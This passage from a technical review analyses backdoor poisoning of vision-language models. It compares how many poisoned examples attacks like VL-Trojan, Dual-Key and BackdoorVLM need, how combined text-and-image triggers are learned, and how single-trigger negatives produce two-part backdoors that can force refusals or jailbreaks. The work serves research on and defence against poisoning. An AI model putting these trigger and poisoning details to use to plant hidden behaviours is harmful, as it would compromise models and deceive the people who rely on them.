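| 23 | 0.1% of about 23,200 | Jiawei Liang and colleagues | VL-Trojan above 80%, ordinary image triggers near 0% |
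| About 58 | 0.25% of about 23,200 | Jiawei Liang and colleagues | Optimised patch 96.7%, text trigger 1.0% |
| 116 | 0.5% of about 23,200 | Jiawei Liang and colleagues | VL-Trojan 99.8%, plain patch 37.3% |
| About 116 | 0.5% of about 23,200 | Siyuan Liang and colleagues | Text triggers from 4.8% to over 99% |
| 116 | 0.16% of about 72,500 | Jiawei Liang and colleagues | VL-Trojan nearly 100%, plain patch 26.8% |
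| 200 | 1.0% of 20,200 | *BackdoorVLM* | Fixed refusal: rare word 100%, noise square 0% |
| 700 | 0.2% of 350,000 | Siyuan Liang and colleagues | Up to 97% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% of 21,000 | *BackdoorVLM* | Noise square: fixed refusal 99.0%, picture swap 65.4% |

The row with 700 examples comes from a test meant to resemble a large, noisy tuning set. Only one row in the table has a higher count, although the 0.2% rate is one of the lowest and the team presents it as extremely low. VL-Trojan's rate is slightly higher, at 0.25%, but amounts to only 58 examples. VL-Trojan would therefore take much less work for an attacker who has to place examples in a public dataset one by one.

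The poisoned-example counts don't give a single ranking of triggers, because the experiments used different models, patches and tests. A plain patch worked more than a third of the time with 116 examples on OpenFlamingo, while a noise square never produced the fixed refusal with 200 on LLaVA-1.5. The OpenFlamingo test counted any mention of a banana in the output, which is easier to achieve than the exact sentence required on LLaVA-1.5.

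### Whether the rate or the count decides

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the benchmark's 200 would also be enough in a tuning set the size of LLaVA-1.5's. If it depends on their share of the tuning data, the attacker would need about 6,700, or 1% of that set. Collecting more clean data could protect a developer only if the share matters.

The best evidence comes from models that handle only text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, so the largest model had over twenty times as much as the smallest. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training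 data, each containing the trigger followed by gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well in both and took effect at a similar stage of training. This is hard to explain if success depends on the poisoned share of the training text.

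Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the way attackers poison VLMs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the ASR. They ran each setting five times. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API.

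The fine-tuning test shows that unrelated clean data barely dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show what happens when the model sees more refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The team included one such refusal for every poisoned example. The additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which have little bearing on how a model should treat harmful requests, so the ratio of compliance to refusal on harmful requests stayed at one to one throughout. The test with gibberish had no such balance and gave the same result.

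No published VLM experiment appears to hold the poison count fixed while increasing the clean data step by step. In the nearest equivalent, part of the VL-Trojan study, Jiawei Liang and colleagues also placed 116 poisoned examples in a dataset about three times as large as LADD, which lowered the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.16%. On COCO, VL-Trojan's ASR hardly changed, from 99.8% to nearly 100%. The plain patch dropped from 37.3% to 26.8%, but the overlay rose from 30.7% to 37.2%. If the poisoning rate were decisive, all the weak triggers should have become much weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the larger dataset has a different task, describing the differences between two pictures, and because VL-Trojan's ASR was too close to 100% to reveal a modest effect.

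The table also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate. The plain patch failed on OpenFlamingo with 58 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.25%. Siyuan Liang and colleagues included a plain patch among the attacks they tested with 700 poisoned examples out of 350,000, a rate of 0.2%. They report individual results only in a chart, but its scale starts at 70%, which suggests that no attack scored lower. The rates in the two tests are nearly equal, while the counts differ by a factor of twelve, so the count explains the difference better. However, the larger test also used far more training data, of a different kind.

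The benchmark's test of longer training supports the same conclusion. With five passes through the data, the model trains on poisoned examples 1,000 times instead of 400, while the poisoning rate stays at 1%. The extra passes made the noise square more effective on the goals that concern only wording, so the poisoning rate was not what had limited it on those goals.

Beyond some point, adding poisoned examples makes little difference. *Phantasia* (2026) describes a VLM attack that makes the model answer the attacker's question about the picture instead of the user's. Raising the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 increased the attack success rate from 73.07% to 73.27% in question answering, and from 20.42% to 20.51% in captioning. More poisoned data evidently could not fix the low success rate in captioning. The test varied only the number of poisoned examples, so it does not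 show how clean data affect the result.

A simple calculation shows why the answer might differ between a rare word and a faint image trigger. Suppose that a share $r$ of the clean examples happen to produce the same internal feature as the trigger. With $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples, a model that cannot tell these look-alikes from real triggers minimises its loss by giving the attacker's response, whenever the feature is present, with probability

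$$P = \frac{M}{M + rN}$$

If the trigger is a word that never occurs in the clean data, $r$ is zero and $P$ is 1 however large $N$ becomes. The attacker then only needs enough examples for the model to learn the association, whatever the poisoning rate. If the encoder cannot distinguish the triggered pictures from ordinary ones, $r$ is 1 and $P$ equals the poisoning rate. Between these extremes, the attacker's response is the more likely one when $M$ exceeds $rN$.

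The benchmark gives a rough estimate of $r$ for the noise square. After tuning with 1,000 poisoned examples, LLaVA-1.5 gave the fixed refusal on 99.0% of inputs with the square and 0.1% of inputs without it. If the refusals without the square come from look-alikes, $r$ is about 0.001, or about 20 of the 20,000 clean examples. The 200 poisoned examples at the 1% poisoning rate would still outnumber these look-alikes ten to one. Confusion with ordinary pictures therefore cannot explain why the square failed at that rate, and slow learning is the more likely cause.

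In a dataset the size of LLaVA-1.5's, the same 0.1% share would be about 665 look-alikes, more than three times the 200 poisoned examples. A larger clean dataset could then protect against the square but not against the rare word. This estimate depends on a rounded percentage from one training run, and a model may learn to separate look-alikes from real triggers as it trains on more of them. An experiment could test this by tuning LLaVA-1.5 on a fixed number of poisoned examples and increasing amounts of clean data, once with the word as the trigger and once with the square.

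## Whether combined triggers really use both halves

An attack with a combined trigger can succeed even if the model has learned only one half of the trigger. To check whether the model uses both halves, researchers train it on both and then show it one half at a time.

The test can separate several kinds of backdoor. A two-part backdoor fires only when both halves are present. An either-half backdoor fires on the word alone or the patch alone. A text-dominated backdoor fires whenever the word is present, with or without the patch. A backdoor can also depend only on the patch.

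All four rules fit ordinary poisoned data equally well, because every poisoned example contains both halves of the trigger and every clean example contains neither. The data therefore do not determine which rule the model learns. If the word is easier to learn than the patch, the model can reduce its loss to almost nothing by using the word alone, and further training then does little to teach it the patch.

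Single-trigger negatives are training examples that pair one half of the trigger with the normal response. They remove the ambiguity because a model whose backdoor activates on the word alone gets some of them wrong.

Suppose the attacker adds one text-only negative for each fully triggered example, so that half of the training inputs containing the word are paired with the attacker's response. A model that cannot detect the patch minimises its loss by giving that response a probability of one half whenever the word appears, so its ASR should be the same with the word alone as with both halves of the trigger. A model that detects the patch perfectly should have an ASR of 100% with both halves and 0% with the word alone. Between these extremes, the two rates should add up to about 100%, because the attacker's response is correct for half of the inputs with the word. The gap between the two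 rates measures how much the model uses the image.

The sum is only a rough guide, because models usually give their most probable answer instead of choosing at random. A model that cannot detect the patch will give the attacker's response nearly every time if it puts that response's probability slightly above one half, and hardly ever if it puts it slightly below, so the gap is small in both cases.

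### Dual-Key and the first single-trigger negatives

Walmer and colleagues used such negatives in Dual-Key, their attack on older question-answering networks. They wanted a backdoor that needs both triggers so that users would be less likely to set it off by accident. Their controlled test paired the word "consider" with a square in the picture.

The team divided the poisoned 1% of the training data into three equal parts. The first, about 0.33% of the training data, had both triggers and the attacker's answer. The second had only the word and the third only the square, and both kept the correct answer. To check whether these single-trigger examples were necessary, the team also trained networks on data where the whole poisoned 1% had both triggers.

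| Square | Negatives | Text-only ASR (%) | Image-only ASR (%) | ASR with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | no | 100.0 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Plain magenta | yes | 22.7 | 0.05 | 78.5 |
| Optimised | no | 98.2 | 0.02 | 100.0 |
| Optimised | yes | 1.1 | 0.22 | 98.3 |

The two rows for the optimised square are the most informative. Used alone, the square had an ASR of 97.3%, so the network could learn it. When it was paired with a word and the network was trained without negatives, it had almost no effect. A shortage of examples cannot be the reason, since the networks trained without negatives had three times as many fully triggered examples as those trained with them. The network ignored the square, although it was a usable trigger, because the word alone was enough.

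With negatives, the optimised square produced a nearly perfect two-part backdoor, while the plain one did not. Averaged over plain squares in five colours, the word alone still set off the backdoor on 29.1% of questions, and the word and square together did so on 74.4%. For five optimised squares, the averages were 7.4% and 91.6%. Each pair of averages adds up to about 100 (103.5 and 99.0), as the calculation predicts.

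The detector often misses a plain square, and a picture with a missed square gives the network the same information as a text-only negative. As a result, the network sometimes fires on the word alone and sometimes fails to fire when both halves are present.

More poisoned data reduced this problem but did not remove it. The team varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%, negatives included:

| Poisoning rate | Plain: text-only ASR (%) | Plain: ASR with both (%) | Optimised: text-only ASR (%) | Optimised: ASR with both (%) |
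|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45.1 | 66.7 | 1.3 | 91.1 |
| 0.5% | 34.7 | 75.7 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| 1% | 22.7 | 78.5 | 1.1 | 98.3 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 85.8 | 0.8 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 87.1 | 0.9 | 98.8 |

The optimised square with 0.1% poisoning did better on both measures than the plain square with 10%, so a hundred times as much poisoned data did not make up for a weak image trigger. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.21 points for the plain square at 10% and 0.12 for the optimised one.

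The network relied less on the word when the square was easier to detect. When the plain square grew from 5% to 20% of the picture's shorter side, text-only ASR fell from 41.5% to 9.7%. Placing the plain square at random positions raised text-only ASR from 22.7% to 36.8%, but random placement made hardly any difference with the optimised square.

The pattern held across ten question-answering networks and four detectors. Depending on the network and detector, text-only ASR averaged between 12% and 32% with plain squares and between 2% and 15% with optimised ones. Networks that answered ordinary questions better tended to rely less on the trigger word. With the smallest detector and plain squares, text-only ASR was 27.0% for the smallest network and 14.1% for the largest.

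### Instruction-tuned models without negatives

*BackdoorVLM* ran the same tests of each half alone on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, using 200 fully triggered examples and, at first, no single-trigger negatives. Excluding the concept swap, the text-only ASR was within 3.5 points of the ASR with both halves in 25 of 26 combinations of attack, goal and model. The exception was MABA's picture swap on Qwen2.5-VL, where the ASR was 86.8% with text alone and 96.2% with both halves. Image-only ASR was usually zero and never more than 8.8%.

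The optimised squares in Dual-Key and VL-Trojan made no visible difference here, which agrees with Walmer and colleagues' results without negatives. A better image trigger does not help if the model can fit the training data without using it.

Longer training did not make the models use both halves either. The benchmark's team trained models on the rare word and the noise square together for up to five passes through the data. Throughout, ASR with the word alone matched ASR with both halves, and ASR with the square alone stayed close to zero. Extra passes had made the square more effective when it was the only trigger in training, so models could learn something about the square but did not do so when the word was also there.

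The team presents this as evidence that the imbalance is persistent, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the extra training passes repeat the same data. If firing on the word alone already fits every example, more training on them gives the model no new information about the square.

The concept swap, in which the model calls a car a banana, was the one goal where the image half made a consistent difference:

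| Model | Trigger | No trigger (%) | Text only (%) | Image only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Rare word with noise square | 0.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dual-Key | 1.0 | 22.6 | 9.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 0.0 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MABA | 0.1 | 47.7 | 8.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Rare word with noise square | 3.0 | 29.8 | 5.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dual-Key | 4.8 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 |
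| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 1.5 | 51.4 | 3.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MABA | 0.1 | 37.8 | 3.6 | 50.1 |

In every row, the ASR was 2 to 15 points higher with both halves than with the text alone. The benchmark's team interprets such gaps as a sign that the model learns some association across text and image. The text triggers were far from perfect on this goal, so the image could still raise the ASR.

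Dual-Key's results for this goal need some caution, because its square may make the model write "banana" even without poisoned training. The team optimised the square to make CLIP, the source of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, represent it like the phrase "a photo of a banana", so part of the picture may resemble a banana to the encoder. Showing the square to a clean model would test this, but the benchmark gives no such result.

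### The same models with negatives

The benchmark's team then repeated the tests with two negatives for each fully triggered example, one for each half. Each table cell gives the text-only ASR, then the ASR with both halves, in per cent.

| Model | Trigger | Fixed refusal | Appended phrase | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Picture swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Rare word with noise square | 79.1 / 81.7 | 42.6 / 45.6 | 19.7 / 24.0 | 23.2 / 26.8 | 45.9 / 49.6 |
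| LLaVA-1.5 | Dual-Key | – | – | – | 3.9 / 24.7 | 43.4 / 55.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 9.3 / 98.8 | 0.2 / 96.8 | 0.1 / 99.3 | 2.1 / 62.6 | 26.8 / 77.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MABA | 80.0 / 92.8 | 18.0 / 63.8 | 3.1 / 97.6 | 2.6 / 46.5 | 19.2 / 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Rare word with noise square | 9.8 / 93.6 | 52.0 / 67.1 | 8.4 / 76.8 | 3.2 / 16.4 | 8.8 / 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dual-Key | – | – | – | 0.3 / 33.9 | 3.1 / 95.7 |
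| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 5.8 / 98.4 | 22.1 / 66.8 | 1.3 / 98.9 | 8.7 / 33.8 | 0.2 / 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MABA | 7.3 / 100.0 | 7.3 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 98.3 | 1.4 / 34.1 | 4.0 / 94.6 |

The results don't support the team's general claim that text dominance persists. The team bases this claim on text-only ASR being substantially higher than image-only ASR in all settings, but on Qwen2.5-VL's concept swap, image-only ASR was higher for Dual-Key (0.7% against 0.3%) and MABA (5.7% against 1.4%). In several other settings, both rates were so low that the difference hardly matters. For example, VL-Trojan's appended phrase on LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 0.2% with the text alone and 0.0% with the image alone.

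A test of whether the text dominates should compare the ASR with both halves to the text-only ASR, since the difference is what the image adds. Comparing the text-only and image-only ASRs is the wrong test, because a backdoor that nearly always needs both halves but occasionally fires on the word alone would still have a higher text-only ASR.

By that measure, many of these models use the image. Text-only ASR was below 10% in 22 of the 34 settings. In 12 of those, the ASR with both halves was above 90%, which is close to a true two-part backdoor. VL-Trojan achieved this on LLaVA-1.5 for the fixed refusal, the appended phrase and the jailbreak.

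The claim holds for the simplest trigger on LLaVA-1.5, the rare word with the noise square, where the two rates were never more than 4.3 points apart. The rates ranged from about 20% on the jailbreak to about 80% on the fixed refusal. This range is expected from a model that cannot detect the square and gives the attacker's response a probability near one half. Without the test of the word alone, the 81.7% for the fixed refusal would look like a fairly successful combined trigger.

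The same plain trigger worked much better on Qwen2.5-VL. The fixed refusal appeared on 93.6% of inputs with both halves and 9.8% with the word alone. When the square was the whole trigger, also with 200 poisoned examples, the rate was only 5.2%, so the square was more useful as half of a combined trigger than on its own.

A difference in starting odds could explain this. Suppose the encoder's output contains a weak signal that is 20 times as common in pictures with the square as in pictures without it. When the square is the only trigger, there are 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, so the odds that a picture with the signal is poisoned are 20 to 100, or about 17%. When the word is present, there are as many text-only negatives as full triggers, so the same signal gives odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. The word already separates poisoned inputs from most clean ones, so even a weak image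 signal can be enough to tell full triggers from text-only negatives. This is only a possible explanation, and the benchmark trained a single model in each setting.

The original VL-Trojan attack optimised its square to move patched pictures away from clean ones in the encoder's output. The benchmark describes the square as moving them closer together, which would make it harder to detect. The results suggest that this is a wording error, because LLaVA-1.5 distinguished the square far better than it did plain noise.

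The negatives lowered the ASR with both halves in most settings. In the worst case, the plain trigger's jailbreak on LLaVA-1.5, it fell from 99.9% to 24.0%. The losses were small where the model could detect the image half. For instance, the ASR for VL-Trojan's fixed refusal on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 100% to 98.8%. The ASR for Dual-Key's concept swap on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 26.5% to 33.9%.

The attacker also has to add 400 negatives to the 200 fully triggered examples, which raises the attacker's share of the data from the stated 1% to 2.9%. Walmer and colleagues, by contrast, include the negatives in their 1%. By that count, an attacker limited to 200 examples would have only about 67 with both halves of the trigger. Neither study varied the number of negatives per full trigger, so the number a two-part backdoor needs is unknown.

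### Dividing the credit between text and image

Four success rates are hard to compare by eye when all of them are intermediate, as they are for the concept swap. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) proposed two scores for such cases in *When One Modality Rules Them All*. One divides the backdoor's effect between the triggers, and the other measures whether the triggers do more together than separately. They developed the scores for diffusion models, which generate or edit pictures.

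The scores start from a value $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of inputs that carry a trigger. With text $T$ and image $I$, there are four such sets: neither, text only, image only and both. For a single test example, the value is

$$v(S) = \cos(z_S, z_{\text{target}}) - \cos(z_S, z_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $z_S$, $z_{\text{target}}$ and $z_{\text{clean}}$ are CLIP's representations of the picture the model produces, the attacker's picture and a normal output. The cosine measures how similar two representations are, so $v(S)$ is high when the output is closer to the attacker's picture than to the normal one.

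Trigger Modality Attribution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It credits each player with the average amount that the player adds, over all the orders in which the players could join. With two triggers there are only two orders, so the credit for the text is

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T,I) - v(I)\big]$$

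The first bracket is what the text trigger adds on its own, and the second is what it adds when the image trigger is already present. The credit for the image, $\phi_I$, has the same form with $T$ and $I$ swapped. The two credits always sum to $v(T,I) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole effect of the combined trigger.

The other score, Cross-Trigger Interaction, is

$$\mathcal{I} = v(T,I) - v(T) - v(I) + v(\varnothing)$$

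The interaction score is positive when the two triggers together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they overlap or interfere. Wang and colleagues calculate both scores for each example and average them over a validation set. In their image-editing tests, they attributed nearly all of the effect to the text trigger.

A VLM answers in text, so there is no output picture to compare, but the ASR can take the place of $v$. This is an adaptation, and the resulting scores are in percentage points, not in the units of the original. For Dual-Key's concept swap on LLaVA-1.5 without negatives, the four rates are 1.0% with no trigger, 22.6% with the text, 9.7% with the image and 36.4% with both:

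$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(22.6 - 1.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(36.4 - 9.7) = 24.15$$

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(9.7 - 1.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(36.4 - 22.6) = 11.25$$

$$\mathcal{I} = 36.4 - 22.6 - 9.7 + 1.0 = 5.1$$

The text accounts for 68% of the effect and the image for 32%. The two halves mostly act separately, since only 5.1 of the 35.4 points come from combining them. The table includes three ideal cases for comparison, along with two fixed-refusal backdoors on LLaVA-1.5 trained with negatives. For these two backdoors, the untriggered rate is assumed to be zero, as it was without negatives.

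| Backdoor | Text credit | Image credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: text alone fires it | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal: needs both halves | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ideal: either half fires it | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Dual-Key, concept swap, no negatives | 24.15 | 11.25 | 5.1 |
| Rare word with noise square, fixed refusal, negatives | 80.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| VL-Trojan, fixed refusal, negatives | 54.05 | 44.75 | 89.5 |

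A backdoor that needs both halves of its trigger and one that fires on either half both split credit equally between image and text, so only the interaction between the halves can distinguish them. By this measure, VL-Trojan's backdoor comes close to the ideal case of needing both halves, while the plain trigger works mainly through its text and its square adds almost nothing.

An interaction of 5.1 points is too small to mean much by itself, because the benchmark's two sets of results for the noise square differed by 6 or 7 points on the harder goals. But the interaction is positive for all eight concept-swap backdoors trained without negatives, ranging from 2.1 to 8.8 points, which would be unlikely by chance. The models probably learn a small interaction between the halves on this goal, even when nothing in the training data requires it.

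### When the attacker does not know the encoder

Liang and colleagues built VL-Trojan's triggers on three substitute encoders, including the two on which the image trigger failed, and on the victim's own encoder, always with 116 poisoned examples. The results seem at first to show that the image and text halves of the trigger work together.

| Encoder used to build the triggers | Image trigger (%) | Image and text triggers (%) |
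|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Substitute: ViT-B/16 | 1.1 | 97.7 |
| Substitute: ViT-H/14 | 0.7 | 99.6 |
| Substitute: RN50 | 64.6 | 99.8 |

The patch made with the third substitute, RN50, worked on about two thirds of pictures, and adding text made up the shortfall there too. The text half therefore helps an attacker who has to guess the encoder and may guess wrong.

The experiment has no text-only column, so it does not show whether the two halves work together. A text trigger that reaches 98% by itself would produce the same results as a backdoor that needs both halves. The image column also comes from a separate attack, in which the models were trained on the image trigger alone, so its scores do not show how a model trained on both halves would respond to the image half.

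The team's test of text alone used only 58 poisoned examples, so it cannot fill the gap. With that many examples, the text trigger failed and the optimised patch nearly always worked, so a model trained on the combination may well rely on the patch and ignore the text, the opposite of text dominance. In both experiments, testing the models trained on combined triggers with each half separately would show whether they use both.

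## Why text triggers are learned first

Text triggers usually beat image triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, but on OpenFlamingo an optimised patch worked with too few poisoned examples for a text trigger to succeed. Any explanation has to fit both results. Researchers have suggested that a word gives the model a clearer signal than a patch does, that too little training error remains for the model to learn the patch once it has learned the word, and that VLMs rely more on text than on images even without a backdoor. All three could be true, but they make different predictions about when an image trigger should succeed.

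### Signal clarity

Walmer and colleagues proposed the first explanation of why the older question-answering networks learn text triggers before image triggers. A trigger word reaches the network as a discrete token, but the object detector may distort a patch in the image or miss it. They called this a difference in signal clarity.

VLMs have a similar asymmetry. The language backbone looks up each token in a table of vectors, so a rare word enters it as almost the same few vectors whatever the picture shows. A noise square first passes through the vision encoder, whose layers mix information between parts of the picture. The square therefore slightly changes many vectors, and the changes differ from one photograph to the next.

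Liang and colleagues plotted the encoder's features for clean and poisoned pictures. The two kinds formed separate clusters when the encoder was trained, but overlapped heavily when it was frozen. The team also plotted the victim encoder's features for pictures with patches optimised on substitute encoders. These patches did not separate poisoned pictures from clean ones well either, which fits the failure of two of them as image triggers.

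The overlap creates a conflict during tuning. Let $z$ be the features of a clean picture and $z'$ the features of the same picture with the patch. The clean examples teach the model to give the normal response to $z$, and the poisoned examples teach it to give the attacker's response to $z'$. If $z$ and $z'$ are nearly the same, the model has to give two different answers to almost the same input. It can do this only by magnifying the small difference between them. In the simplest case, where the model's score for the attacker's response is a weighted sum of the features, the patch changes the score by

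$$w \cdot (z' - z)$$

The weight vector $w$ must have a length of at least $10 / \lVert z' - z \rVert$ to raise the score by 10. If the patch moves the features half as far, the weights must be twice as large, and they take longer to learn. If the encoder is trainable, tuning it can instead move $z'$ away from $z$.

The plots reduce features with hundreds of dimensions to two, so pictures that overlap in a plot may still differ in some other direction, and a frozen encoder may keep some information about the patch. The results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest that it does. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the noise square produced the fixed refusal on 99% of inputs although the encoder was frozen, so the encoder must have passed on enough information to detect the square. The square's signal was faint, and the model needed more examples to learn it.

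Signal clarity can also explain why triggers of the same type differ so much in effectiveness. Siyuan Liang and colleagues found that six ordinary characters were a poor text trigger while six rare symbols were a very good one, and replacing the whole photograph works far better than adding a small square. But signal clarity can't explain why Walmer and colleagues' networks ignored the optimised square, a clear image trigger, when trained on it together with a word.

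### Competition during training

A small logistic model shows how a word can prevent a network from learning a patch. Suppose the probability of the attacker's response is

$$p = \sigma(b + w_T s_T t + w_I s_I i), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and $i$ is defined the same way for the patch. The signal strengths are $s_T = 1$ for the word and $s_I = 0.2$ for the patch. The weights $w_T$ and $w_I$ start at zero, and training changes them. The bias $b$ is fixed at −5, so the model gives the attacker's response with probability 0.7% when there is no trigger.

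Every poisoned example contains both the word and the patch. On each one, gradient descent increases the weights in proportion to the signal strength and the remaining error:

$$\Delta w_T \propto s_T(1-p), \qquad \Delta w_I \propto s_I(1-p)$$

The patch's weight therefore grows a fifth as fast as the word's. Its contribution to the score is its weight times its signal, which is also a fifth as strong, so the patch contributes a twenty-fifth as much as the word. When the two contributions add up to 10, the word accounts for 9.62 and the patch for 0.38.

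| Trigger shown | Score | Probability of the attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | −5.00 | 0.007 |
| Image alone | −4.62 | 0.010 |
| Text alone | 4.62 | 0.990 |
| Both halves | 5.00 | 0.993 |

A fivefold difference in signal strength has produced what is practically a text backdoor. Further training changes this little, because the error on a poisoned example has fallen from 0.993 to 0.007, so each example now changes the weights about 150 times less than it did at the start.

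If the patch is the only trigger, its contribution can also reach 10, but this takes 25 times as many training steps. The same calculation fits both results of the benchmark's longer training test. The noise square improved on some goals when it was the only trigger, but stayed near zero when the model trained on it together with a rare word.

This model is not inherently biased towards text. If the patch had a strength of 0.8, text alone would give a probability of 0.75 and the image alone 0.25. With equal strengths, each would give 0.5, and with a patch stronger than the word, the image alone would give the higher probability.

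Real tuning is more complicated. Liang and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which can help the model learn from weak signals. If AdamW made both weights grow at the same speed, the word would contribute 8.33 and the patch 1.67. The word alone would then give 0.97 and the patch alone 0.03, so the word would still dominate.

When training includes one text-only negative for each fully triggered example, the probability of the attacker's response to the word settles near 0.5, because the full triggers then push the word's weight up by 0.5 and the negatives push it down by the same amount.

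Negatives with only the word cannot cancel the patch's push, because they do not contain the patch. That push is now $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, about 75 times stronger than without negatives, when it had fallen to $0.2 \times 0.0067$, or about 0.0013. Negatives with only the patch hardly affect this, because the patch alone still gives a probability near zero.

The model can become a true two-part backdoor if the bias also changes. With a bias of −15 and a contribution of 10 from each half, both halves together give a probability of 0.993, and either half alone gives 0.007. But the patch has a weaker signal, so it needs a weight of 50, compared with 10 for the word. This may be why negatives worked well with optimised patches but not with the noise square on LLaVA-1.5.

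Competition also predicts that the model will learn more about the image when the word alone doesn't work well. The concept swap in *BackdoorVLM* fits this prediction.

Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation in their study of image-editing models. They think text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so training reduces the loss through the text trigger rather than the image trigger. They also suggest that the model discards fine image details that are hard to align with text. They did not test either idea directly, but they checked that the image triggers could work. Three image triggers succeeded on 61% to 78% of inputs when trained alone, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger.

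Competition alone does not predict the result of another experiment. Some of the poisoned examples contained only the image trigger and the attacker's target picture, so the text trigger could not reduce the error on them. According to the logistic model, training on these examples should have kept strengthening the image trigger until it worked. Yet the image's credit was at most 0.14, while the text's was at least 0.74. Perhaps the image signal was so weak that the vision-language model needed longer training.

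### A general preference for text

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the text trigger's advantage to VLMs being more sensitive to text instructions than to visual features, which leads them to prioritise text when they learn a combined trigger. If so, models without a backdoor should also favour text. Several studies have tested this by giving models an image and text that contradict each other.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs in *Words or Vision*. They gave each model a question about a picture, along with a passage that supported a wrong answer, and warned it that the text might contain errors. They then looked at the questions that the model answered differently when given only the picture than when given only the passage. The text preference ratio is the share of these questions on which the model, given both, chose the passage's answer, leaving out those where it chose neither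 of its earlier answers.

| Model | Photographs (%) | Documents (%) | Website brands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The misleading passages lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs from 79.5% to 28.7%. Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text" and suggest that it comes from the large amount of text-only data used to train the language backbone. But in the same table, the preference for text varied widely between models, and some mostly followed the picture.

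In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions and asked four models to report either what was in the picture or what the caption claimed. When asked about the picture, LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the five datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL did so on two others. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often made the opposite error, naming the object in the picture when asked about the caption.

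Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. After the early layers, the classifiers could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, so the models had encoded both inputs and the preference arose from how they used them. In Qwen2.5-VL, amplifying a single attention head, one of the small units that move information between tokens, could shift answers towards the picture or the caption.

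Whether a model favours text or the image also depends on the difficulty of the task. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes tests of six VLMs on mathematics, science and spatial questions. Across models and tasks, the bias ranged from 74.4% towards text to 56.8% towards the image. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, models followed the written description for small networks but relied almost entirely on the picture for networks with 32 or more links.

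A model might follow text because it gives more weight to text, or because the text contains stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these two causes. They measured how strongly four models favoured each answer given only the question, given the text and given the picture. They then predicted the models' choices when both were present, using the formula

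$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s_J$ is the log-odds of the answer the text supports over the answer the picture supports. $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the picture, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are their weights in the model, and $\pi_0$ is the model's bias before it receives either input. The team fitted the weights on examples where at most one input was degraded, by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. On new examples, including ones where both inputs were degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in $s_J$, depending on the model.

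With clean inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture evidence. This is unsurprising, since the passage states an answer outright while the model has to interpret the picture. The models did not consistently give text more weight. Qwen2.5-VL gave text 1.06 to 1.45 times as much weight as the picture, but Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave it only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much.

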